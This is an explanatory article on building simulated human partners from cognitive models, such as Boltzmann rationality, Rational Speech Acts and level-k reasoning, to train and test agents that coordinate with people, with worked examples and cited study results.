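# Simulated human partners built from cognitive models: training and testing agents that coordinate with people

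## What a simulated human partner is and when to use one

A simulated human partner is a computer program that takes a person's place while developers train or test an artificial system, called the agent, on a shared task. The task might be cooking in a shared kitchen or keeping a car in its lane. These agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and they need far more practice than volunteers can give them.

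Developers can build the partner from a cognitive model, which derives behaviour from stated mental processes such as goals, beliefs or a limited memory. The main alternative is a fitted model, which learns to predict human actions from recordings and assumes little about the mind. The most common form is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy that copies recorded human actions. Both approaches require modelling a person, which is laborious. Using a copy of the agent itself as the partner takes much less work.

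### Why practice with a copy fails

Self-play, which trains an agent with copies of itself, produced the programs that beat the best human players at Go. Cooperation is harder for self-play, as a small game shows. Two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and each earns 1 point. Otherwise they collide and earn nothing. Each solution is a convention, which means it is one of several ways to coordinate and works only if both partners follow it.

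Let *p* be the probability that the agent keeps left. Its copy keeps left with the same probability, so keeping left scores *p* on average and keeping right scores 1 − *p*. The two choices are equally good when *p* is one half, but a lucky run of passes on the left raises *p* above that. Keeping left then scores higher, so learning pushes *p* towards 1. Another training run, with different random numbers, ends with *p* at 0. The agents from both runs score 1 with their copies. With a newcomer who is equally likely to keep left or right, either agent passes half the time and so averages 0.5.

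No agent could beat 0.5 with that newcomer in a single meeting. Self-play falls short of what is possible when people favor one side. If 80% of them keep right, an agent that knows this keeps right and scores 0.8. Self-play training doesn't include that information, so half of its runs produce agents that keep left and score 0.2 with people, and the average over runs stays at 0.5.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and rely on hints. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve self-play agents with one method, varying only the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with themselves, but only 2.52 in cross-play, where an agent plays with partners it did not train with. In one case, an agent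 hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner read the hint as "play your second". Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, which shuffles the colour labels separately for each player during training and makes most such private codes useless.

They also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who averaged 9.15 points with a leading self-play agent and 15.75 with the other-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so a high score with those agents did not guarantee a high score with people.

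People bring their own conventions to a game. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated how often each card played in Hanabi would fail if players used only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than that in games between people, but 0.6 points more often in simulated games between rule-based agents. The human games came from a website whose community publishes a system of conventions, so casual players probably rely on conventions less.

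Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) also pointed out, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, that a partner's mistakes in a cooperative game hurt both players, whereas an opponent's mistakes in a competitive game help the agent. The harm is greatest when the agent planned on perfect play. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks fill pots with onions and deliver soup. In a ring-shaped kitchen, their self-play agents usually expected traffic to move in one direction and kept colliding with people until the person gave way.

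Most of the evidence that self-play agents coordinate poorly with people comes from agents trained in a single environment. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which self-play across many generated kitchens produced agents that cooperated well with people. In the paper's own foraging task, however, varying the environment did not remove private conventions. With unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar layouts, the self-play agent scored about half as much as one that had also practised with a range of partners.

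### The game, the partner and the best response

The corridor, the kitchen and Hanabi are all shared-reward games: every player receives the same reward. Formally, a two-player game of this kind consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of the next state from the current state and both players' actions, a reward function *R*, a distribution of starting states and a time limit *H*. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write π for the agent's policy and μ for the partner policy. The expected score of the pair is

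$$J(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}R(s_t,a_t,b_t)\right],$$

where *a* is the agent's action and *b* the partner's. Self-play looks for the π that maximises *J*(π, π). A best response is the policy that earns the most with a given partner or, if partners vary according to a distribution *P*, the most on average:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim P}\left[J(\pi,\mu)\right].$$

All of the agent's information about people comes from *P*. If *P* is wrong, the agent can still be an excellent best response to it, and the error will not show in the training score.

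What should μ look like? A partner that always takes the best action is a poor stand-in for a person, and so is one that errs at a fixed rate regardless of the stakes. Many cognitive models therefore end in a rule called Boltzmann rationality:

$$\mu(b\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,b))}{\sum_{b'}\exp(\beta\,Q(s,b'))}.$$

Here *Q*(*s*, *b*) is the value of action *b* in state *s*, which is the reward the partner can expect from taking that action and carrying on. The number β sets how strongly these values affect the partner's choice. When β is above 0, the partner makes an error less often the more reward it would lose. Suppose fetching an onion is worth 1 and fetching a plate is worth 0. With β = 0 the partner picks each half the time, with β = 1 it fetches the onion 73% of the time, and with β = 3 it does so 95% of the time.

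Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β can be interpreted only if the reward scale is known. *Q* also depends on what the partner expects the agent to do next. The formula doesn't specify that expectation, and much of the work in building a cognitive model goes into specifying it.

### The training loop

To begin training, the program draws a goal for the partner, such as filling the left-hand pot, along with parameters such as β and how many steps ahead the partner plans. It then freezes these settings, though the partner still responds to events in the kitchen. The agent and partner play one or more episodes up to the time limit. The agent observes the partner's movements but not its goal or β. Afterwards, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The program then draws a new partner, and the cycle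 repeats until the agent's score stops rising.

Drawing the simulated partner at random keeps the agent from specialising in one imaginary person. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) does this outside shared tasks, sampling a new receiver for each episode. One version draws two parameters of a belief-updating model uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, and another chooses among several models of how people revise their beliefs.

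The partner is frozen because, if it kept learning alongside the agent, the two could develop a private convention, as copies do. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, froze their training partners so that the agent had to adapt to them. Freezing also simplifies the mathematics. Carroll and colleagues treated the partner's choices as part of the environment, like the soup's cooking time, which turns a two-player problem into a single-agent one. They got the best results by starting in self-play and shifting gradually to the human model.

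The goal is hidden, so a good agent has to infer it from what the partner does. An agent with no memory of earlier steps can infer little about the goal.

### One partner for training, another for testing

An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns to exploit whatever earns reward, including quirks of its simulated partner that no person shares. If it is tested with the same partner, exploiting those quirks raises its score, even though it wouldn't help with people. Carroll and colleagues therefore cloned a training partner from half of their recordings of human play and a human proxy from the other half. The proxy is a fitted model that is held back from the agent's training and used to estimate how well the agent would do with people. They also trained a reference agent directly with the proxy. The gap between the two agents' scores measures how much performance the first agent lost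 by training with a slightly inaccurate partner.

A planning agent can do much worse when its model of its partner is inexact. In the two kitchens where Carroll and colleagues could run such an agent, it did well when it had the exact model of its test partner, the proxy. When it used the training clone as its model instead, it got stuck in loops with the proxy, although both clones came from the same pool of players.

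*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains its agent with 16 partners and tests it with 16 new ones generated by the same procedure. This can detect whether the agent has memorised individual partners, but not whether it relies on a habit that the procedure gives to every partner. The equivalent weak test with a cognitive model is to hold back some values of β during training. A harder test uses a partner with a different structure, such as one that forgets when none of the training partners did, or a proxy cloned from human data.

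Testing an agent with a proxy, even a good one, does not replace testing it with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) includes trials with both human proxies and 40 participants in Overcooked. Agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents, which the paper attributes to participants' varying experience with the game.

### Cognitive models as simulators

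*Cognitive Models as Simulators*, a short paper by Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022), states most plainly the proposal to let agents learn from cognitive models instead of people. Its test case is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses the offer. If the responder refuses, neither player is paid. The players do not share a reward, since any money the responder gets comes out of the proposer's share, but both lose if they fail to agree.

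The simulated responder came from Nobandegani, Destais and Shultz, in *A Resource-Rational Process Model of Fairness in the Ultimatum Game*, which treats people as making good use of limited mental effort. The responder compares the offer with what it expected to get. It estimates the difference in utility from a limited number of mental samples and accepts if the estimate is positive. Negative emotions increase its loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and positive emotions reduce it.

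The agent played proposer and chose among eleven offers, from 0% to 100% of the money in steps of 10%. For each offer it kept a count of acceptances and refusals. Before each trial it used those counts to draw a plausible acceptance rate for every offer, multiplied each rate by the utility of the money it would keep, and made the offer with the highest product. This method, called Thompson sampling, tries uncertain options often at first and less often later. Nobandegani and colleagues ran ten such agents, which settled on offering 50% over 10,000 trials with a neutral responder. In separate runs of 100,000 trials, they settled on 60% for a responder in a negative state and 40% for one in a positive state.

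Each agent learnt with a responder in one fixed emotional state, so none had to recognise a mood or switch between offers, though Nobandegani and colleagues describe the agents as adapting to the responder's emotion. Neither the 2022 paper nor the workshop version (Nobandegani and colleagues, 2023) reports games between these agents and people. The results establish that a simple learner can find a best response to the model, but not whether its offers suit people. The 60% figure gives some reason to check. If the proposer values money in proportion to its amount, offering 60% is better than offering 50% only when the responder refuses at least a fifth of even splits. People in ordinary experiments almost always accept even splits, and an experiment with angry participants could show whether they refuse that many.

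An agent that starts learning with real users performs badly at first and annoys them, which is known as the cold-start problem. A year before the ultimatum-game paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Using Cognitive Models to Train Warm Start Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed using the simulator only to prepare the agent. It would train on a cognitive model first, then keep learning with each user.

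Their first case was a phone application that sends a limited number of notifications to encourage running. The developers had a large record of runs, but it didn't show the contexts in which people decided not to run or how notifications affected them. A model combining the record with theories of memory and decision-making supplied the missing information. The pre-trained agent seemed likely to affect behaviour more than agents that ignored context. The second case was a driving aid meant to intervene only when the driver is distracted. The driver was simulated in ACT-R, a general model of human perception, memory and action. In 2021 the user study of the running application was under way and the driving experiment was still planned, so this paper too offers a method more than evidence that it works with people.

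### What the method saves and what it assumes

Simulated partners can play much faster than people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues ran 4,096 Overcooked kitchens in parallel on one graphics processor, at around 30,000 frames a second. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, a person took one minute to play 300 steps. At these rates, one second of simulation covers as many steps as 100 minutes of human play, which would cost about $32 at the $19.46 an hour that Zhang, Liang and colleagues paid their participants. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of the game. The simulated partners were also neural networks, and a cognitive model that plans several steps ahead at every move will run more slowly.

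Simulation also spares participants the agent's early mistakes. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025) describes an agent that gives people visual feedback to help their thinking. The paper notes that the agent's first attempts are nearly random and could badly harm users' performance, so it learns with simulated users first. The paper suggests then fine-tuning the agent for each real user, because transfer from simulation is usually imperfect.

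The drawback is that the agent's effectiveness is "bounded to the validity of the cognitive model", as Zhang, Wang and colleagues put it. The model's list of goals has to include what people actually want. Its range of parameters has to cover the people the agent will work with, but by default most cognitive models describe an average person. The simulated partner must also respond to the agent roughly as people would, even though people change their behaviour once they work out what the agent is doing. Better parameter values can fix some of these faults. Others are misspecification, a mismatch with real people that no parameter setting removes, and the agent will learn to exploit it.

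Strouse and colleagues trained an agent without human data or a cognitive model, pairing it with 32 self-play partners and earlier, less skilled versions of each. When playing with 114 human participants, it outscored an agent trained with a behaviour-cloned partner. A cognitive model therefore has to offer something that a varied set of self-play partners does not. It has the best chance where people have goals or limits that those partners would never show, and where practising with real people is dangerous, as with the distracted driver. The case for using one is much weaker in a one-minute cooking game with willing players online.

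## Building a partner for language tasks with the Rational Speech Acts model

People leave out much of what they mean and rely on the listener to infer it. Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, imagine a bakery that sells a plain apple pie, an apple pie with a crumb topping and a Black Forest cake. A customer who orders "apple pie" will probably get the plain one, because someone who wanted the topping would have mentioned it. Linguists call this a pragmatic inference. It depends on both what the words literally mean and what the speaker could have said instead. An agent that talks with people has to understand such omissions and know when it can safely leave things out itself. A simulated partner that takes every word literally gives the agent little practice at either.

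The Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model turns this kind of inference into a short calculation. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced it in 2012 and tested it with reference games. In these games, a speaker knows which of several objects is the target and sends a message to a listener, who tries to pick the target. Both win if the listener picks correctly.

### The three parts of the model

Suppose one face wears glasses and another wears glasses and a hat. The speaker can say only "glasses" or "hat". Write *s* for a face and *u* for an utterance, and let ⟦*u*⟧(*s*) be 1 if the utterance is true of the face and 0 if it is not. The calculation starts with a literal listener, who rules out the faces that the word doesn't fit and chooses evenly among the rest:

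$$L_0(s\mid u)=\frac{[\![u]\!](s)}{\sum_{s'}[\![u]\!](s')}.$$

On hearing "hat", this listener always picks the face with the hat. On hearing "glasses", the listener picks each face half the time.

The pragmatic speaker chooses words according to how well they would work with the literal listener:

$$S_1(u\mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(\alpha\left[\log L_0(s\mid u)-C(u)\right]\right)}{\sum_{u'}\exp\left(\alpha\left[\log L_0(s\mid u')-C(u')\right]\right)}.$$

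This is Boltzmann rationality, with the rationality parameter α in place of β. The value of an utterance is the logarithm of the probability that the listener picks the right face, minus a cost *C*(*u*) for effort such as extra words. A false word has a value of minus infinity, so the speaker never uses it. With no costs, each word's weight is *L*₀ raised to the power α. The speaker always says "glasses" for the hatless face, because no other word is true of it. For the other face, with α = 1, "hat" has a weight of 1 and "glasses" 0.5, so the speaker says them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

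The pragmatic listener works backwards from this speaker by Bayes' rule:

$$L_1(s\mid u)=\frac{P(s)\,S_1(u\mid s)}{\sum_{s'}P(s')\,S_1(u\mid s')},$$

where *P*(*s*) is the probability that a speaker would refer to *s* at all, before anyone says anything. If the two faces are equally likely, a listener who hears "glasses" picks the hatless face with probability 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75. With α = 4 the speaker almost always says "hat" when there is one, using "glasses" only once in 17 times, and the listener's probability rises to 17/18, about 0.94.

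Utterance costs and prior expectations can weaken the inference. If "hat" costs 1 unit more than "glasses" and α = 1, the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.63, because the speaker may have avoided "hat" to save effort. If there are no costs but the face with the hat is three times as likely to come up, the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

### Training a speaking agent and a listening agent

To train an agent that speaks, the developer supplies a simulated listener *L*, which can be *L*₀ or *L*₁, and freezes it. The agent's policy π then minimises

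$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P,\;u\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\left[-\log L(s\mid u)+C(u)\right].$$

In each round, the program draws a target, the agent produces an utterance, and the listener returns the probability of picking the target. *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* (White, Mu and Goodman, 2020) used this loss with a literal listener. In the game with two faces, the agent would learn to say "hat" for the face with the hat and "glasses" for the other. It would succeed in 75% of rounds with a literal listener and in 87.5% with a pragmatic listener whose α is 1.

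With *L*₀ as the listener, the loss is the negative of the pragmatic speaker's utility. A fully trained agent therefore always produces the single best utterance, like an RSA speaker with a very large α. To make the agent vary its wording as *S*₁ does, a developer can subtract from the loss 1/α times the entropy of the agent's choices, which measures how evenly they are spread across the possible utterances.

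An agent that listens needs a simulated speaker. The program draws a target, the speaker *S*₁ chooses a message, and the agent assigns a probability *q* to each object. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P,\;u\sim S_1(\cdot\mid s)}\left[-\log q(s\mid u)\right].$$

Suppose the agent plays 600 rounds with a speaker whose α is 1, and each face is the target in half of them. On average, the speaker says "glasses" 300 times for the hatless face and 100 times for the other, and says "hat" 200 times. The hatless face is the target in 300 of the 400 rounds in which the agent hears "glasses", so the agent's loss is lowest when it gives that face a probability of 0.75. In larger games, too, the loss is lowest when *q* equals *L*₁, so the agent ends up as a pragmatic listener without applying Bayes' rule itself.

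The agent's interpretations also depend on the α of the speaker it trained with. After training with α = 4, the agent assigns a 94% probability to "glasses" meaning the hatless face. If real speakers pick any true word at random, "glasses" means the hatless face only 67% of the time.

### Word meanings, alternatives and levels of reasoning

In a small game, the developer can write the word meanings by hand as a table of ones and zeros. For pictures, the meanings usually have to be learned. White and colleagues trained one network to encode images and another to encode descriptions, and made the literal listener more likely to choose an image the better its code matched the description's. A word can then fit one picture better than another, whereas in the table it can only be true or false.

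A model of a speaker shouldn't always require literal truth. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) replaces that requirement in the speaker's formula with a score for following the norms of a speech act. For example, someone who reads a notice aloud has to say what is printed there but doesn't have to believe it.

The list of alternative utterances matters as much as their meanings. Without "hat" on the list, "glasses" fits both faces equally well and the pragmatic listener has to guess. Adding "hatless" at no extra cost has the same effect, because each face then has a word that identifies it better than "glasses" does. If "hatless" costs 2 units and α = 1, the probability that the listener picks the hatless face on hearing "glasses" rises back to 0.70. A developer who adds words to make the partner more realistic can therefore remove the inference the agent was meant to practise.

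The program can score every possible utterance when the vocabulary is tiny, but not when speakers can say whatever they like. White and colleagues also tested a shortcut in which a network proposes five descriptions of the target without using the other pictures, and the RSA formula ranks them. More candidates brought little improvement. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a large language model proposes the candidates instead, and separate calls to the model estimate how likely the context is given each one.

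The partner needs fewer levels of reasoning for the game with two faces than the full model has. As Duff and colleagues explain, a listener can solve games of this kind by assuming that the speaker picks a true word at random. "Glasses" is the only true word for the hatless face and one of two for the other, so this listener assigns the hatless face a probability of 0.67.

A harder game has a red circle, a red triangle and a blue circle, with no word for "blue". A random speaker says "red" half the time for either red object, so the word doesn't favour either one. A pragmatic speaker usually calls the triangle "triangle", which identifies it, but has no word that identifies the red circle. A listener who hears "red" can therefore infer that it means the red circle, with probability 0.6 if α = 1 and 0.89 if α = 4. A developer who wants the agent to handle such cases has to include the pragmatic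 speaker. In principle the levels can continue without limit, but most RSA models of listeners stop here.

### Learning to approximate the calculation

Scoring alternatives at every turn is slow, so White and colleagues trained a network to produce good utterances directly. They called this amortisation because the computation for the reasoning is done during training, and little is needed afterwards. The network takes the target and the other pictures as input and generates a description word by word. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss given above for a speaking agent. That loss has no sum over alternative utterances, so training doesn't require listing them.

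Ordinary gradient methods can't pass through the choice of a word because it is a discrete step. White and colleagues used a smooth approximation to the choice, which let the listener's response guide each word. They also trained a network of the same design by trial and error, with only a reward of 1 or 0 for the listener's final guess, and it failed to learn a game with colour patches. A simulated listener is thus much more useful if developers can differentiate it, meaning calculate how small changes in a message would change its response, than if it only returns a guess.

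In the colour game, listeners picked the right patch from the amortised speaker's descriptions 94% of the time, compared with 67% for a speaker that ignored the other patches. The amortised speaker was also much faster than either RSA method that scored alternatives. When White and colleagues left certain colours and shapes out of training in a simpler game, the amortised speaker came closer to the full RSA calculation than any other speaker they tried.

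These listeners were neural networks trained on separate data. They interpreted the amortised speaker's descriptions more accurately than descriptions written by people, which suggests that they are imperfect substitutes for human listeners. The speaker's wording had also drifted away from ordinary English. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) found this problem to be far worse with a large vocabulary.

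### How well the model predicts people

In Frank and Goodman's original experiment, the model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with people's bets on which object the speaker meant. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, showed that this correlation is little evidence about pragmatic reasoning. Such reasoning could single out one object in only about 17% of the trials. In many of the others, either the word already identified the object or reasoning could not identify it.

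Sikos and colleagues ran a larger version with 3,374 people, each of whom played a single round. The model predicted speakers' choices well, with a correlation of 0.93. When one word was more informative than the other, about 90% of speakers or more chose it. For listeners the correlation was 0.87, but a simpler model that combined literal meaning with how much each object stood out did at least as well. Listeners rarely took into account that speakers had chosen their words with the listener in mind.

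Listeners reason more pragmatically over many rounds. In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) gave people 66 trials each. The model fitted their average choices with a correlation of 0.997, with α at about 2.5 for speakers and 1.6 for listeners. But at the individual level, most speakers matched the pragmatic speaker, while a mixture of reasoning depths described listeners much better than a single type did.

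In *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, Mayn and Demberg (2026) repeated the listening task with more people and different pictures. In both studies, the easier trials were structured like the glasses-and-hat game, and the harder trials were structured like the game with the red circle.

| | Franke and Degen | Mayn and Demberg |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners analysed | 51 | 254 |
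| Correct on easier trials | 77% | 72% |
| Correct on harder trials | 57% | 62% |
| Literal listeners | 30% | 34% |
| Listeners who solve only the easier trials | 56% | 26% |
| Pragmatic listeners | 14% | 40% |

Part of the difference in the middle group probably comes from the pictures. Mayn and Demberg had found that the pictures of monsters and robots in the older experiment raised scores on the easier trials for reasons unrelated to pragmatic reasoning.

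With α = 1, the pragmatic listener would score 75% on the easier trials and 60% on the harder ones, very close to Mayn and Demberg's averages. But about a third of the participants were near chance on both kinds of trial and 40% did well on both, so a developer couldn't represent everybody with one simulated listener. These groups are approximate. About 30% of people did better on the harder trials than on the easier ones, which no version of the model predicts, though guessing accounts for some of this. People with higher scores on tests of logical reasoning and of understanding others' mental states chose the target more often, while working memory had no clear effect. Duff and colleagues argue that depth of reasoning isn't a fixed trait, because people start with strategies that take little effort and adopt more demanding ones when those fail.

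This suggests training agents with a pragmatic simulated speaker but a mix of literal and pragmatic simulated listeners. Suppose an agent earns 1 point when the listener picks the hatless face. It can say "glasses", or it can highlight the face on the screen for a 0.1-point penalty, an option the listener doesn't know about. If every listener is pragmatic with α = 4, "glasses" earns 0.94 on average and highlighting earns 0.9, so the agent learns to use the word. If a third of listeners are literal, "glasses" earns only 0.80, so highlighting is better. An agent trained only with pragmatic listeners would rely too much on listeners to infer its meaning when some of them are literal.

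The estimates in the table also come from games in which people believed that another person had sent the message. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* compared child and adult speakers and found that listeners' beliefs about the speaker affect how they interpret the message. In an earlier study by Mayn and Demberg, people who knew a simple computer program was choosing the words interpreted them literally. A simulated listener fitted to conversations between people could therefore be too pragmatic to stand in for someone who knows the speaker is a machine.

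### Language agents tested with people

Few studies have trained a language agent with a simulated RSA partner and then tested it with people. Of the two that come closest, one trained its agent with a listener that wasn't an RSA model, and the other used an RSA model of the listener but did no training.

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to describe pictures over repeated rounds. In each simulated round, the model proposed four descriptions, and a neural listener guessed the picture from each. Training favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess, so it rewarded success and penalised message cost, as the RSA speaker's utility does. In photograph games with human listeners, the agent's messages became 41% shorter over a game, while success rose by about 15%. An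 agent trained only for success was more accurate but used much longer messages. Training only to reduce cost shortened the messages but made them less successful.

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) asked 114 people to watch 24 changing readings from four drones under time pressure and click on any that became critical. A briefing before each scene told them about either most or few of the problems to come. One voice assistant announced each problem in full, in order, until it ran out of speaking time. The other planned its alerts with an RSA model of what the listener already knew. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, the RSA assistant could say just "battery low" and use the time saved for another problem.

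People caught 85.8% of problems with the planning assistant and 78.5% with the other assistant. After a shortened alert, their first click was correct 92.7% of the time, although the words alone would have led to a correct choice only 29% of the time. The planner also chose which problems to mention and when, so Das and colleagues don't attribute the whole gain to shorter alerts. People could also have achieved this result without reasoning about why the assistant chose its words, because a literal listener who remembered the briefing would understand "battery low".

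In the experiment, people who had heard about few of the problems gained 11.5 percentage points with the planner. Those who had heard about most of them gained 3.3 points, which is too small a gain to distinguish from chance. Earlier tests with simulated listeners had predicted that the planner would help well-informed people most.

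## Building a partner that reasons a limited number of steps about others

In the Rational Speech Acts model, each pragmatic player reasons about a simpler one. Level-k reasoning, which economists developed to explain how people play strategic games, applies the same kind of ladder to actions. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about anyone else, and usually picks at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. With μ*ₖ* as the policy of a level-*k* player, the rule for every level above 0 is

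$$\mu_k=\arg\max_{\mu}\ J(\mu,\mu_{k-1}).$$

A simulated partner built this way takes the agent's likely actions into account, but only to a fixed depth.

### Two rescuers and two rooms

Suppose two rescuers enter a burning building and each must choose a room without talking to the other. Room A holds 6 victims and room B holds 4. One rescuer can clear a room, so the team saves 10 people if they split up, 6 if both go to room A, and 4 if both go to room B.

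A level-1 rescuer expects the other rescuer to pick each room half the time. Going to room A then saves 8 people on average and going to room B saves 7, so it goes to room A. A level-2 rescuer expects this and goes to room B. A level-3 rescuer expects the other to go to room B, so it goes to room A. The table shows how many people each pair saves.

| | Level 1 (room A) | Level 2 (room B) | Level 3 (room A) |
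|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (room A) | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Level 2 (room B) | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Level 3 (room A) | 6 | 10 | 6 |

Two rescuers complement each other when their reasoning levels differ by one, but rescuers at the same level choose the same action when the task requires different ones. Two level-2 rescuers save fewer people than two level-1 rescuers, so deeper reasoning doesn't help by itself. If the rescuers did best by meeting in the same room, a level-2 rescuer would choose the same room as a level-1 rescuer, and so would rescuers at every higher level.

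All these results depend on the level-0 rule. Let *q* be the probability that a level-0 rescuer goes to room A. A level-1 rescuer saves 10 − 4*q* people on average by going to room A and 4 + 6*q* by going to room B, so room B is better when *q* exceeds 0.6. If level-0 rescuers tend to go to the bigger room, level-1 rescuers go to room B, level-2 rescuers go to room A, and every room choice in the table changes.

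If an agent trains with a level-1 partner that assumes level 0 is random, it learns to go to room B, and the team saves 10 people every time. But if real people reason one step above someone who heads for the bigger room, they also go to room B, and the team saves only 4.

### A mixture of levels

In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, players at each level expect to meet a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of people at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution:

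$$f(k)=\frac{\lambda^{k}e^{-\lambda}}{k!},$$

where λ is the average number of reasoning steps. A level-*k* player knows the relative sizes of the lower groups but ignores the possibility of meeting anyone at level *k* or above, and so expects a level-*h* partner with probability

$$g_k(h)=\frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}f(l)},\qquad h<k.$$

With λ = 2, 14% of people are at level 0, 27% at level 1, 27% at level 2, 18% at level 3 and the rest higher. In the plain level-k model, a level-3 rescuer is certain that the other will go to room B. In the cognitive hierarchy, the level-3 rescuer believes the other is at level 0 with probability 0.2 and at levels 1 and 2 with probability 0.4 each, so the other seems equally likely to go to either room. The level-3 rescuer still goes to room A, but expects to save 8 people instead of 10.

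An agent faces the same uncertainty. If level 0 is random, about 57% of this population goes to room A. The agent does best by going there too, which saves 7.7 people on average. It could save 10 if it knew its partner was at level 1, or at level 2.

An agent can't learn its partner's level in a single meeting, but over repeated meetings it can infer the level from what the partner does. Li, Li and colleagues (2019) developed this idea for self-driving cars in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*. They cite earlier driving research in which a car acting at one fixed level could do badly when the other driver was not exactly one level below it. For example, if level-1 drivers yield at a merge and level-2 drivers take the gap, a car that always acts at level 2 merges smoothly with a level-1 driver but competes for the gap with another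 level-2 driver.

Their method gives the car a model of the other driver at each level. Above level 0, the modelled drivers are Boltzmann-rational, so one odd manoeuvre doesn't rule out a level. The car starts with a probability for each level and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every move. If levels 1 and 2 are equally likely at first, and each takes its preferred action 80% of the time, one action preferred by level 1 raises that level's probability to 0.80, and a second raises it to 0.94. The car then picks the plan with the highest expected reward, subject to a limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state.

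Li and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulated traffic. The method can only choose among the levels on its list. This limit hardly matters in the two-room game, because the agent needs to know only which room its partner prefers. On a road, if the level-0 rule is wrong, all the models may predict the other driver badly.

### Training the levels as successive best responses

In larger games, developers can't work out the best responses by hand, so they find them by reinforcement learning. They write a level-0 policy, train a level-1 policy with it as the partner, freeze level 1, train level 2 with level 1 as the partner, and continue for as many levels as they want. To build a cognitive hierarchy instead, they draw the training partner for each game from all the lower levels.

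Hu and colleagues tried both methods in Hanabi while developing other-play. They expected the ladder to discourage arbitrary conventions and knew that such models had predicted human decisions in other settings. Neither method produced agents that scored well in cross-play.

They found this unsurprising in hindsight, because both methods fail in a much simpler game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. A level-1 policy trained with a random level-0 partner learns to pull an arbitrary one of the 1-point levers. Level 2 and every higher level copy that choice, so adding levels does not make it less arbitrary. Another training run can settle on a different lever, so policies from two runs match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. If both pulled the tenth lever, they would score 0.9.

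Players at each level have more information to use in Hanabi, because hints have a literal meaning. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got the method to work by changing how they trained it. Their level-0 player picks any legal move at random. Its hints are true but carry no hidden message, so level 1 learns to rely on what they literally reveal. Level 1 has little reason to give good hints, since its random partner ignores them, but level 2 has a reason because its level-1 partner acts on them.

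Cui and colleagues first trained five levels in sequence, for 24 hours each. The level-5 policy learned the quirks of the particular level-4 policy it trained with. It averaged 22.77 points out of 25 with that policy, but only 17.04 with level-4 policies from other runs. The pair lost all three lives in 0.4% of games when the level-4 policy was familiar and in about 20% when it was not.

They then trained all five levels at once for 24 hours, regularly giving each level an updated copy of the level below. Level 5 now scored 23.47 with its own level-4 partner and 23.16 with level-4 partners from other runs. A partner that keeps changing exposes the learner to more situations, and its moves early in training are too random to support a private code.

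Unfreezing the partner helped without allowing the private conventions that freezing normally prevents, because each level adapts only to the level below it. Level 4 adapts to level 3 and never to level 5, so levels 4 and 5 can't develop a private convention together.

Cui and colleagues also trained an agent with all the levels at once. About three quarters of its partners came from levels 4 and 5. The table compares the methods in cross-play and with a human proxy, which Cui and colleagues cloned from 208,974 online games.

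| Training method | Cross-play | With the human proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Level-k, in sequence | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, all levels at once | 21.42 | 14.59 |
| Level-k, all levels at once | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| Best response to all the levels | 23.29 | 16.59 |
| Other-play | 21.77 | 8.55 |

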